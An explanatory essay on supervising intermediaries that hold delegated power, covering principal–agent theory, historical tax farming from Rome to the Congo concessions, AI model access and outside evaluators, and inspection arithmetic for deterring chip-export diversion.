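# Supervising contractors, resellers and evaluators that hold powerful capabilities

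## Principals, intermediaries and what is handed over

Delegation means giving someone else a task, along with some of the power needed to do it. The principal is the party that delegates the task and wants it done in its interest. An intermediary is an outside party that stands between the principal and the people affected, and holds some of the principal's power, goods or access. States hire private firms to build weapons and run water supplies, and many long practiced tax farming, which meant selling private bidders the right to collect a tax, usually for a sum fixed in advance. AI companies let other firms resell access to their models and let outside laboratories test the models. The principal then has to supervise the intermediary through some mix of payment, inspection, audits, threats of dismissal and limits on access.

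### A house for sale

Selling a house is a small, familiar example. In the United States, the owner hires a broker, who often hangs a lockbox containing the house key on the front door. Agents from other firms, who bring possible buyers, open it with a device or phone app. The owner's power to let people in therefore passes to the listing broker, then to agents the owner has never met, and then to buyers, their relatives and home inspectors.

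The National Association of Realtors, the American brokers' trade body, tells agents from other firms to arrange each visit with the listing broker, box or no box, unless that broker has waived the requirement. Local associations that want cover under the national insurance scheme must also follow the National Association of Realtors security rules. Nobody may hang a box without the owner's written authority. A temporary code has to expire within 72 hours or stay under the listing broker's control. Keyholders must report a lost key immediately, fines can reach $15,000, and the local association must audit all keys at least once a year. (The audit is softer than it sounds, since a signed statement that the holder still has the key will do.)

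Agents still misbehave. In its notice *Lock Box Security*, the New Jersey Real Estate Commission warned licence holders that some of them were letting clients look around alone and that houses were being left unlocked afterwards. If something goes missing, the owner bears the loss and usually has no contract with the agent who left the house unlocked.

### Hidden action and hidden information

A *hidden action* is conduct by the intermediary that the principal cannot observe directly, such as whether the agent stayed with the visitors. *Hidden information* is something the intermediary knows and the principal does not. For example, the listing broker may know that another month on the market would bring a better offer.

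The terms "hidden action" and "hidden information" come from Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, who thought that the older insurance terms, "moral hazard" and "adverse selection", fitted only special cases. (Economists call the intermediary the "agent", a word that in AI now also means a system that carries out tasks by itself.) Arrow's standard example of hidden action is the doctor, whose diligence the patient cannot check. With hidden information, the principal may watch everything the intermediary does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. An example is a factory manager in a planned economy who keeps quiet about how much the plant could produce, to avoid a harder target.

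CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* widens the definition of hidden action to include conduct that a court could not verify. This matters for supervision because a penalty clause is of little use to a principal that is confident a contractor cheated but cannot prove it to a judge.

### What unseen effort costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) treats agency as a contract under which an intermediary performs a service for a principal and receives some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the intermediary will not always decide as the principal would wish. The resulting cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the intermediary spends on guaranteeing its own good conduct ("bonding", such as posting a deposit), and the "residual loss" from the bad decisions that still get through. Jensen and Meckling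 expected some residual loss in most relationships. A principal that spends sensibly will stop adding supervision before misconduct reaches zero, because preventing the last of it would cost more than the harm it does.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the mathematical version. The principal sees a result x, which depends partly on the intermediary's effort e and partly on luck. In the simplest form, x = e + luck. Before the work starts, the principal announces a pay rule s(x), chosen to make the average of x − s(x) as large as possible under two conditions. The intermediary must do at least as well as it could elsewhere, or it will not sign. The pay rule must also make the intermediary prefer the effort the principal has in mind to any other.

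The difficulty comes from the condition that the intermediary must prefer the effort the principal wants. A flat wage protects the intermediary from luck but gives it no reason to work. Pay that rises and falls with x gives it a reason, but also makes it carry risks it does not control, and a party that dislikes risk wants compensation for carrying it. So the principal has to tie pay to an imperfect signal and accept some loss. Holmström proved, under fairly general assumptions, that the best contract when effort is hidden is strictly worse than the best one when effort is visible.

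In Holmström's worked example, a repairman's effort makes a machine run longer on average, though any one breakdown may be bad luck. If the owner could see effort, the repairman would get a flat wage of 1/4 and supply effort of 1. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)², where x is the value of the machine's running time. The repairman gets only 1/16 if the machine fails at once, and much more if it runs for a long time. Effort drops to 1/2, and total welfare (the owner's profit plus the repairman's utility at half weight) drops from 3/4 to 9/16.

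*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, describes three special cases in which the loss disappears. In the first, luck does not affect results. In the second, the intermediary does not mind risk, so the principal can in effect rent the whole business to it for a fixed sum and let it keep what it earns. In the third, certain results could only come from slacking, so the principal can punish those results severely without ever punishing an honest worker.

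The 1979 paper's proof about extra information is more useful for supervisors. It shows that a further signal is worth having if and only if it reveals something about effort that the outcome does not already reveal. Even a very noisy signal can help if it is free to collect. If the machine has a part that the repairman cannot influence, finding out which part failed allows a better contract. This is the theoretical argument for logs, inspections and back-checks (a back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an auditor or inspector has already reported). The theorem does not settle how much any of them is worth once it has a price.

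Real pay often differs greatly from what the model predicts. Arrow pointed out that doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, and attributed much of the difference to professional ethics, reputation and the cost of writing complicated contracts, all of which the model omits. Holmström later concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms often do damage, and cited the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell fake accounts. The claim that principals lose out when they cannot observe an agent's effort still holds, but the case for responding with performance pay is much weaker.

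### Contractors, resellers and evaluators

A *contractor* works for the principal, is paid by it, and holds whatever the job requires, such as tools, passwords or legal authority. Bad work hurts the principal first, but it usually hurts others too. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes towns that began hiring private firms to manage their water in the 1980s. The contracts covered price, quality and the upkeep of the pipes. Many of the firms persistently skimped on upkeep anyway, which put the people who drank the water at risk, and over the next two decades many towns took the service back.

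A *reseller* passes a capability on to customers and is paid by them. It holds stock, or the right to open accounts, and it earns more by selling more, including to people it should turn away. Its typical offence is *diversion*, passing a controlled good to someone who is not allowed to have it. Diversion need not cost the principal any money, since the manufacturer of a diverted chip has already been paid for it. This is one reason a manufacturer may not look very hard for diversion, which harms outsiders or the state that imposed the control.

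An *evaluator* tests or audits, and it is not obvious who its principal is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluation of leading AI models typically happens when the developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work. Either way, the developer controls the terms. But regulators, customers and the public rely on the verdict, and a lenient one harms them while suiting the developer. An evaluator can also wrong the developer by leaking what it saw. The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, alongside a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and describes evaluators as dependent on company goodwill.

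### Objects, permissions and copies

What a principal can do about misuse depends on what the intermediary holds. The real estate brokers' rules require that the device that opens a lockbox be one that people cannot readily copy. The house key inside the box is usually an ordinary key, which an agent can have copied in half an hour. A temporary code stops working when it expires, wherever the agent is.

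| What the intermediary has | Examples | Can the principal count it? | Can the principal recall it? | Can the principal trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical object, in one place at a time | Lockbox key, computer chip | Yes, by taking inventory | Yes, if it can find the object and the holder gives it up | By serial number, when somebody goes and looks |
| Access that the owner can switch off | Temporary door code, account with an AI company | Yes, from its own records | Yes, for all future use | Yes, if it logs each use, though a log shows an account and not the person behind it |
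| A copy that stays with the holder | Cut key, design file, model weights | Only the copies it gave out itself | No; the holder can promise to delete it but can hardly prove it | Barely, until a copy turns up somewhere |

*Revocation* means withdrawing access or authority. It works best on accounts and codes, but even there it does not undo what the user has already done or learned. A *copyable capability* is one that somebody can duplicate while the original stays in place. Examples include designs and software exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program).

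### Model weights, hosted access, safeguards and testing

An AI model can fall under either of the last two rows, depending on how its developer shares it. The core of a model is its *weights*, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Whoever has a copy can run the model without its developer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the weights are a file that can be copied cheaply. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Websites can later remove the file, but people who saved it can still use it or post it elsewhere. Thieves could also obtain unpublished weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

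The alternative is *hosted access*, in which the model stays on its owner's machines and customers send requests and receive answers. The owner can log this use and end it. (Bengio and colleagues use the term only for access through an app and list access by code separately; here it covers both.) Customers can still copy part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*.

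*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a model from doing harm. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use after release. They layer these measures because each one fails fairly often. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The owner of a hosted model can repair a weak filter for every customer at once, but someone who holds the weights can delete the filter or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

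*Pre-release testing* checks what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail before customers get it. Developers do much of this themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that developers also decide which outsiders can test a model and what form their access takes. Most outside testers have had little more access than an ordinary customer, but this has begun to change. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement between developer and evaluator that covers access rights, information security, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Deeper access should improve the tests, but it also makes the evaluator another outside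 party that holds powerful capabilities.

### Enlisting the like-minded

So far the principal has had a contract and the power to end it. Abbott and colleagues argue that a lot of governing through third parties does not work that way. They reserve the word delegation for a conditional grant of authority, which the principal must be able to take back. *Orchestration* is their name for something looser: a governor finds a party that already shares its goal, and that party helps voluntarily. The governor offers money, guidance or official approval, and can make its support conditional, but it cannot give orders. (They use "intermediary" only for the party enlisted in this looser way, and "agent" for the one under contract.)

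The governor faces a trade-off between competence and control, because a capable hired agent may be unwilling to do what the governor wants, while a willing volunteer may not be able to. In Kosovo after the war, for example, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation worked through local groups that believed in it, mostly multi-ethnic organisations run by women and young intellectuals. All sides despised these groups for refusing to take sides, and the groups achieved little.

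Abbott and colleagues see a continuum between the two, and the rules for AI evaluators fall at different points along it. In Kalkar and colleagues' account of the new state laws, California passed an act in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but does not require developers to use a designated evaluator. That is close to pure orchestration, because the state contributes only its approval. Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, which is much more binding.

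A relationship can also move along the continuum without anyone deciding that it should. Delegation, in this strict sense, requires that the principal be able to take back what it granted. A contractor that has kept a copy still has the capability after losing the contract, and the former principal can then rely only on persuasion, inducements and whatever a court will enforce.

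## Paying the intermediary: what tax farming shows

For more than two thousand years, rulers have had to pay people to collect taxes, and they have tried most of the possible ways of paying them. The job stayed roughly the same while the pay changed, so tax collection is a good case for studying how the way intermediaries are paid affects their conduct. The job also gives the intermediary power over other people. A tax collector with the wrong incentives can ruin a village and still send the ruler more money than before.

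### One formula for three contracts

Let R be everything the collector takes in. Most of the arrangements that historians have found then fit a single formula:

pay = a + bR

Here a is a fixed sum, and b is the fraction of each extra unit of revenue that the collector keeps. In a *wage contract*, b is 0 and a is the salary. In a *share contract*, b is between 0 and 1. In a *rent contract*, b is 1 and a is negative, so the collector pays the ruler a fixed sum and keeps all the revenue. The rent contract is tax farming proper, and the ruler can set the rent by auction or by bargaining.

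Coşgel and Miceli (2007), in *Tax Collection in History*, use this division because the more usual one, between private collectors and public officials, reveals little about how collectors were paid. Prussia gave state officials a share of the excise, a tax on goods sold inside the country. The Ottoman Empire paid private collectors wages to gather one of its levies, while its soldiers and palace servants bid for tax farms. A soldier who bought a tax farm had the same reason to squeeze taxpayers as a merchant who bought one.

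### What the ruler can measure

Coşgel and Miceli argue that a ruler's choice of contract depends on what the ruler can measure cheaply. In their model, revenue depends on the collector's effort and on the tax base (the amount of taxable activity that year), which neither side knows in advance. The ruler can survey the tax base before collection starts, count the tax afterwards, or watch the collector work. A survey or a count has a fixed cost, while the cost of watching grows with the amount of work to watch.

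A ruler who can watch tax collectors work can pay them a wage and order the effort he wants. If counting the takings is cheap, he can offer the collectors a share. If surveying the tax base is cheap, he can charge them a rent fixed in advance. He can also leave the surveying to bidders, whose offers will reflect what they found.

Rent contracts have an extra advantage in this model. The collector knows the year's tax base before deciding how hard to work, and goes on until the last unit of effort (measured in money) brings in just one more unit of tax. A collector on a share contract has to plan for an average year. A salaried collector does less still, because the ruler also has to pay for supervision and so orders less effort. (As in Holmström's model, a share below 100 percent makes sense only if the collector dislikes risk.)

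It follows that tax farming suits volatile taxes, and Coşgel and Miceli find that rulers farmed out customs duties, which moved with wars and exchange rates, more often than excises. The books kept at salt mines and customs houses made their yield fairly easy to estimate, so rulers farmed out those revenues more often than the taxes on blacksmiths and small shops. Share contracts were rare because somebody had to count and divide the takings. This was slow work when crops varied in size and ripeness, and in towns the collector could bribe the clerks who did the counting. By this account, Prussia was an exception because it levied its excise only in cities, where the takings were easy to count.

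The model fits the evidence less closely than it seems to, because Coşgel and Miceli seldom have figures for these costs and mostly argue from what they must have been. The model also leaves out the possibility that collectors rob the taxpayers. Its ruler wants net revenue, and its collector chooses only how hard to work.

### A collector who can also steal

Suppose the revenue collected is R = 100 + e + x. The 100 comes in regardless of what the collector does. The collector adds e by honest effort, such as tracking down people who owe tax, and x by unlawful seizure, such as charging the same household twice. Effort costs the collector e²/40 and seizure costs x²/40. The ruler sees only R.

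One more unit of effort earns the collector b and costs e/20, so the collector stops at e = 20b. The same calculation for seizure gives x = 20b. A pay rule that rewards revenue therefore produces equal amounts of effort and seizure.

We compare the contracts by taking the legal revenue (100 + e) and subtracting the collector's costs and any output destroyed. A seized unit only changes hands, so it leaves this total unchanged. But seizure usually does further damage. For example, a family that loses its ox cannot plough. We therefore assume that each seized unit also destroys one unit of the taxpayers' output.

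| | Wage (b = 0) | Half share (b = ½) | Rent (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest effort, e | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Seizure, x, if the collector can get away with it | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total without seizure | 100 | 107.5 | 110 |
| Total with seizure | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Most the ruler could receive, with seizure | 100 | 115 | 120 |

Under a rent contract without seizure, legal revenue is 120 and effort costs 10, leaving a total of 110. With seizure, the collector spends another 10 on seizing and taxpayers lose 20 of output, which reduces the total to 80. The total therefore rises with b if there is no seizure and falls with b if there is.

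The last row shows why a ruler might choose tax farming anyway. A bidder who expects to take in 140 at a cost of 20 can offer up to 120 for the right to collect. An honest bidder, who expects to take in 120 at a cost of 10, can offer only 110 and will lose the auction. The intermediary hasn't cheated the ruler, who ends up 20 better off than under a wage, but the taxpayers lose 40 on top of the legal tax. *The Transition from Tax farming to Public Tax Collection* (Jaaidane, 2019) gets a similar result from a fuller model in which the collector also polices tax fraud. The private collector picks the same tax rate and level of enforcement as a profit-seeking king would, and both are higher than a benevolent planner would choose.

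How badly the farm performs depends on how much seizure destroys. If it destroyed nothing, the half share would give the highest total, 105, because moderate incentives would raise more honest revenue than they wasted on seizing. If one unit is destroyed for each unit seized, the total is 100 − 20b², so any reward for revenue lowers it.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed the general form of this problem for workers with several tasks. When pay depends strongly on the task that the principal can measure, workers shift effort away from the tasks it cannot measure. A flat wage can therefore be the best contract even when a good measure of one task exists. The tax example is similar, but there two activities raise the same number and the principal wants only one of them.

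The example is unfair to farming because it assumes that the salaried collector hands over every coin, whereas real officials embezzled. An official keeps all the revenue he can hide, so b is 1 on that revenue regardless of the contract. Officials could also take a smuggler's bribe at no loss to themselves, whereas a tax farmer who let a smuggler through gave up his own money. A wage works well only with supervision, and supervision can pay for itself. If an inspector could verify effort at a cost of half a unit for each unit of effort, the ruler should order e = 10, and the total would be 102.5. That is higher than the total under any of the three contracts when seizure is possible, but early states had very few inspectors.

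### Rome: supervisors with a stake

By the third century BC, the Roman Republic was auctioning tax contracts to the highest bidder. The buyers were the *publicani*, private contractors who also supplied the army. Their contracts ran for a fixed term. According to *The Publicani and the Governors of Asia* (2025), this was tied to the term of the censors, the magistrates in charge of public contracts. In principle, the winning bidder carried the risk of a bad year, and the state did not need to know what a province could yield.

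It did need somebody to restrain the publicani once they were at work, and that was the senators' job. HuffPost (2010), drawing on the historian Ernst Badian and the sociologists Kiser and Kane, reports that senators bought stakes in the tax companies they were supposed to regulate. This was illegal, so they kept their shares off the register. A senator with a hidden share earned more when the company seized more, which left the taxpayers with nobody to complain to. (Secret stakes need not mean a stock market. Poitras and Geranio (2016) found that the surviving Roman sources do not support the common claim of heavy trading in these shares.)

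Roman tax farming became more exploitative in the late Republic, according to *The Perils of Privatization* (2016). The emperors then abolished it for some taxes and brought it under closer central control for others. Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller (2022), in *Tax collection in the Roman Empire*, describe the change as a move from auctions to census-based administration. This fits Coşgel and Miceli's theory well, because a state with a census can estimate the tax base itself instead of relying on bidders.

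But *Publicani in the Principate* (McLeister 2016) shows that private contractors still collected much of Rome's tax revenue under the emperors. An emperor who regarded the provinces as his own had more reason to protect them than a senator with a hidden share, so part of the improvement may have come from a change of principal while the contract stayed much the same.

### Auctions and loans in England and France

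A king who does not know what a tax is worth can find out by auctioning the right to collect it, known as a tax farm. Suppose three bidders value the farm at 100, 95 and 80 because some know the district better and can collect more cheaply. In an open auction with rising bids, the second bidder drops out at 95 and the price stops just above that. The crown has found the cheapest collector and captured most of the value without conducting its own survey. With more bidders, the gap between the top two valuations is usually smaller and the crown gets a better price.

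The crown also needs very little staff, because it only has to run the auction, receive the rent, and investigate farmers who fail to pay. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, think that competitive farming was the best system available to a ruler with high collection costs and no need to borrow. France auctioned small farms parish by parish until the early sixteenth century. Elizabeth I of England began farming out the customs in 1568, and a letter of 1576 describes her waiting for every offer, "to the end that she may choose the highest". According to Johnson and Koyama, historians agree that she got more from her farmers than she ever had from direct collection.

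Then kings began borrowing from their tax farmers. A farmer would advance money against future tax payments and deduct the loan from later rent. But the king could take the advance, cancel the lease and sell the farm to somebody else. He lost only the difference between the old rent and the new bidder's offer. Competition among bidders got the crown a good price, but it also shrank that difference and so made it cheaper for the crown to default.

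French kings defaulted often. Balla and Johnson (2009), in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, report that 26 of the 68 largest farms between 1598 and 1655 had their leases broken. Johnson, in *The Cost of Credibility*, describes Antoine Feydeau, who acquired two farms between 1619 and 1623 and lent the king money. The crown forced a worse lease on him by threatening to default. When it pressed him for more in 1626, he fled the country and the king confiscated his property.

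Both monarchies ended up giving the farms to a small group of financiers. England merged its main customs farms into one Great Farm in 1604. France merged its farms in stages and had a single company by 1681. A cartel could lend more safely than Feydeau could, because its members could all stop cooperating at once and leave the king to collect the taxes himself, at greater cost. (Coşgel and Miceli doubt that credit explains farming, since the farmers had to borrow from the same lenders that the king could have approached. Johnson and Koyama's model suggests an answer: lenders could reasonably trust a group that was able to punish the king more than they trusted the king.)

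The Great Farm's rent rose from £112,400 a year to £172,500 by 1638, but the crown did not push for the maximum because it regarded the farmers' profit as the price of their loans. Both crowns also shared the farmers' risk by granting rebates in wartime and after other shocks, so they rarely received the fixed sum in the contract.

The arrangement did not last in England. Parliament took the customs farms away in 1641 and refused to repay the king's debts to the farmers. The farmers got their positions back after the monarchy returned in 1660, but the crown cancelled the customs contract in 1671 and appointed salaried commissioners. It did the same for the excise in 1683. Johnson and Koyama argue that England's taxes were already fairly uniform, and that investment in the customs administration during the cartel years made direct collection cheaper still, so the crown had less and less to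 lose by dropping the farmers. The crown had less reason to invest in this way when it auctioned the farms competitively, because the bidders were measuring the potential revenue for it.

They call the break with the farmers inevitable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two countries. Other historians point to a war with the Dutch and a quarrel between the Lord Treasurer and the head of the new syndicate. Still, later events support their view. After 1688 Parliament began to guarantee the government's loans, the Bank of England opened in 1694, and the state no longer needed tax farmers as bankers. *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) credits the move to direct collection with transferring the farmers' profits to the government and greatly improving English public finances, compared with both the old system and France.

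### The General Farm

The French cartel, the Company of General Farms, survived until the Revolution. White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, attributes this to the crown's difficulty monitoring employees and borrowing cheaply from anyone else. White finds that the farmers earned high returns and absorbed the swings in tax collections, while the crown received less than it could have.

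That seems to clash with Johnson's finding that the real value of the farms' revenue to the crown rose fourfold between 1661 and 1675, as the cartel was forming, although neither trade nor tax rates grew much. But the two claims rest on different comparisons. The cartel was much better for the crown than a system in which the king kept breaking leases and bidders lowered their offers in response. A competent salaried service, which France did not have, would have been better still.

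When the auctions ended, ministers lost their main source of information about what the taxes were worth. In some years the General Farmers earned as much as 37 percent on their investment, well above the return on comparable investments. They spent part of this profit on keeping their position. Cardinal Fleury, chief minister from 1726 to 1742, received 300,000 livres for every lease signed during that time. Courtiers held shares in individual farmers' seats, and when Turgot, a reforming minister, allowed the list of shareholders to become public in 1776, it included royal mistresses and the king himself. As in Rome, people who should have been supervising the collectors got part of their income from the proceeds.

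Reform then became very difficult. In October 1783 the finance minister, d'Ormesson, cancelled the company's lease. Holders of its short-term notes immediately demanded 30 million livres. The company refused to pay, and thirty of the farmers went to Louis XVI to explain what a default would do to the king's finances. The king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease within a week. Only Jacques Necker had managed to shrink the company, in 1780, by buying out twenty of its sixty members at full price.

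The farmers' rents kept rising, from 80 million livres in 1726 to 144 million in 1786, but mostly because the crown raised tax rates. The taxes stayed uneven and expensive to run. In 1713 a quantity of salt that cost 45 livres in Paris cost 60 in the surrounding region, which made smuggling attractive. By 1788 the crown could neither reform the system nor borrow enough to avoid reforming it, and it summoned the Estates General, whose meeting began the Revolution. Revolutionaries later guillotined the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who had been one of the General Farmers.

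### Ottoman farms: short leases, then leases for life

The Ottoman Empire started with a system much like France's. In the sixteenth century it auctioned tax farms for one to three years to small partnerships, which paid in instalments and had to find guarantors. Officials regularly checked their accounts. The farmers bore the risk that revenue would fall short. They also risked losing the lease early, because if the sultan received a better offer, the holder had to match it or leave.

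Balla and Johnson look at 206 contracts from 1535 to 1620 and find that a tenth of them ended within a year, though some of those partnerships may have broken up by themselves. In 1618, four partnerships in turn held the salt works at Salonica. The continual bidding kept the price up, but a collector who may be replaced within a month has little reason to leave taxpayers anything for the next year.

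In 1695 the government began selling the farms for life, which should have fixed this problem, because a holder who expects to collect for thirty years has a reason to keep taxpayers able to pay. But the government was short of money and broke the agreement. In 1714 the sultan took back the life farms in most provinces, and three years later he restored them at prices nearly 50 percent above the original bids. Provincial holders responded by leaving their farms to their heirs when they should have returned them, and some stopped sending money to Istanbul. Ali Pasha of Yanina, one of the boldest provincial rulers, held at least a thousand fiscal estates and conducted his own foreign policy until the state had him killed in 1822.

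The French tax farmers had formed a cartel that could bargain with the king. Balla and Johnson think Ottoman farmers could not do the same because inheritance law and the rules on religious trusts made it hard to pool large amounts of capital. In the eighteenth century, one to two thousand people held life farms, with five to ten thousand smaller farmers and financiers beneath them. Although the sultan could ruin any one of them, he could not govern them all. Selim III returned to short contracts in 1793. Life grants came back in a limited form from 1808 to 1840, and the government was still seizing property to raise money in the 1840s.

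Balla and Johnson do not claim that either system was efficient. The French king was so closely tied to his tax farmers that a fiscal crisis brought down the monarchy. The Ottoman government, by contrast, could not be held to its promises by anyone inside the tax system, and it went on making piecemeal reforms for another century.

### China's salaried tax farmers

Qing China (1644–1911) had a professional civil service, so it did not need to auction its taxes, and by the formula b was 0. Officials qualified by examination, changed posts every three to five years and could not serve in their home county.

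Ma and Rubin (2017) report in *The Paradox of Power* that official Qing spending stayed around 36 million taels of silver a year from 1662 to 1849. Revenue was also largely fixed, although the population nearly tripled during the dynasty. The money left for local government often did not cover officials' salaries, let alone their staff and expenses. Officials made up the difference with surcharges, false weights, rigged exchange rates and forced gifts. Some of their clerks kept a second set of account books marked in secret code. Ma and Rubin cite the historian Chang Chung-li's estimate that officials' unofficial income was about 19 times their official income.

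An official who sends a fixed quota to the capital and keeps whatever else he can collect works under something very close to a rent contract. The emperor had in effect created tax farms without auctions, so he received no money from bidders.

Ma and Rubin argue that emperors put up with this because no law bound them, so they could not credibly promise to leave their officials' wealth alone in an emergency. A high salary, which the emperor could see, was therefore not worth much to an official. Hidden income was safer, provided that the emperor really lacked the means to find it. An emperor could thus keep his officials loyal by paying them little, asking for little tax, and not building an administration that could expose their takings. Fear of revolt limited the extortion somewhat, and the government occasionally punished an official as a warning to others.

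In 1724 the Yongzheng emperor legalised many of the surcharges to give local governments an open source of funds. The reform had some success, but by the end of the century the government had largely abandoned it. The central government could not check how local officials spent the money, and higher officials kept taking it for other purposes now that they could see it. This is the best evidence for Ma and Rubin's theory, though it fits the simpler explanation that monitoring was weak nearly as well.

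This bargain left the dynasty with a poor treasury. In the early eighteenth century, official revenue per head was little more than two days' earnings for an unskilled urban worker. Suppressing the White Lotus rebellion (1796–1804) cost almost 150 million taels, about twice the largest reserve the treasury ever held. In such emergencies the government resorted to confiscation, forced contributions and the sale of offices, which its officials had been hiding their money to avoid.

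### Rubber in the Congo

Evidence on how tax farming affected taxpayers is mostly anecdotal. The best measurements come from a related arrangement, in which a state gives a company the right to extract something from a territory and some powers of government there. European empires did this often, from the East India Company onwards.

The Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. It had few staff of its own. In 1892 it gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two large river basins. The state took 2 percent of their profits, and Leopold was the majority shareholder in both, so he, as principal, had much the same interest in output as the companies that acted as his intermediaries.

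*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies worked. Their European agents earned more when their posts produced more rubber. The agents counted the men in the surrounding villages and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks, as a tax. In one area, meeting this demand took about ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries flogged and killed people who fell short, or held their families hostage. The companies recruited these sentries from other regions so that they would be readier to use violence. Records from July 1902 list 44 imprisoned village chiefs around a single post. To check that soldiers did not waste ammunition, the companies required them to produce a human hand for every bullet they used.

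In the terms of the worked example, nearly all of R was x. The companies also gave little thought to the future, although Abir's contract was for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50. By 1905 they had nearly exhausted the rubber vines, and they left in 1906 amid growing condemnation in Europe. The long leases did not have their intended effect of making the companies look after the vines, because competition from plantations elsewhere was coming and rubber was worth more then than it would be later.

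Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old concession borders with people living just outside to measure the lasting damage. This method, a *regression discontinuity*, relies on the assumption that nothing else that affects the outcomes changes abruptly at the border. That is plausible here, because officials drew the borders around river basins when Europeans had barely mapped the interior. Rainfall, elevation and disease risk look similar on both sides, as do earlier societies, judging by the available evidence.

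The main data come from household surveys in 2007 and 2014. Within 100 kilometres of the border, people inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, against an average of 5.1. Their literacy rate was 15 percentage points lower, and they had roughly a quarter less wealth. Women and children scored about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale of height for age. The estimates are imprecise (the standard error on schooling is about 0.6 years), but the effects are larger in narrower bands around the border. The results also hold when Lowes and Montero exclude everyone within 10 kilometres of the border. Most of the country's other river basins show smaller differences at their edges.

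These figures probably understate the harm, because people outside the concessions also lived under Leopold's rule and the surveys could reach only the descendants of survivors. Historians estimate that around 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the agents' pay from the effects of the monopoly and the armed sentries, since the concessions combined all three.

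Part of the damage seems to have come through village government. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old Anversoise border with families from both sides. Village chiefs inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely than those outside to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or to settle disputes. Villagers had come to rely more on one another, and people with roots inside the concession were more trusting and more willing to share their income.

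## Inspection and penalties: resellers of controlled hardware

A ruler could remove a tax collector's reward for extortion by paying him a flat wage. That is hard to do with a reseller, whose income comes from sales, so the principal has to detect and punish diversion. The best recent evidence on how well this works comes from advanced AI chips. The United States began restricting their export to China in October 2022, and prosecutors have since described in unusual detail how resellers evaded the restrictions and which inspections they fooled.

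### When inspection deters

Suppose a reseller can gain G by diverting a shipment, and the chance of discovery is p. On discovery the authorities seize the goods, so the reseller loses the gain, pays a fine F and forfeits future honest business worth V. An honest reseller simply keeps V. A dishonest one ends up with G + V if nobody notices and with −F if somebody does. On average, honesty pays better when

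(1 − p)G < p(F + V)

or, rearranged, when p is greater than G/(G + F + V).

Seizure makes a large difference to deterrence. If the goods have already crossed the border and the buyer has paid, the reseller keeps G whatever the inspectors find. The reseller is then deterred only if G < p(F + V), so if G exceeds F + V, even certain discovery will not deter it. The table uses invented figures for a gain of $10 million.

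| Reseller | Fine it can pay (F) | Future business (V) | Discovery chance needed if the goods are seized | Discovery chance needed if the goods are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established distributor | $20m | $30m | 17% | 20% |
| Small trader | $10m | $5m | 40% | 67% |
| Shell company | $1m | $0 | 91% | No chance is high enough |

The principal can influence all four quantities, but only within limits. More and better inspections raise p, although a discovery that prosecutors cannot prove in court adds little. Legislators can set a higher F, but no company can pay more than it owns. Prison makes up some of the difference for people within reach of the courts. A manufacturer can raise V by giving reliable distributors a good margin and the prospect of more stock, but this does not deter a company set up to smuggle.

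The principal partly creates the gain G, because a ban makes the banned goods scarce and raises the price buyers will pay. Legal sales reduce G. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. This should shrink the smuggler's margin on those chips if BIS grants licences. Nvidia, which designs the chips, told AP that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which should make them worth slightly less to buyers.

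The formula also treats the reseller as a single decision-maker. In a large company, a sales executive may get much of the credit for a big order while the shareholders bear the fine and the lost business, so a penalty that would easily deter the company may not deter the executive.

### How many boxes to open

An inspector who visits a warehouse holding thousands of servers cannot test them all. Suppose 10 percent are missing and the inspector checks 29 entries picked at random from the stock list. The chance that all 29 servers are in place is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server. The total number of servers hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

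If the reseller fills the gaps with dummies and the inspector recognises one dummy in ten, each check has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 probability of exposing the fraud, because it must land on a dummy and the inspector must recognise it. The chance that 29 checks expose the fraud drops to 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25 percent. Getting back to 95 percent would take 299 checks.

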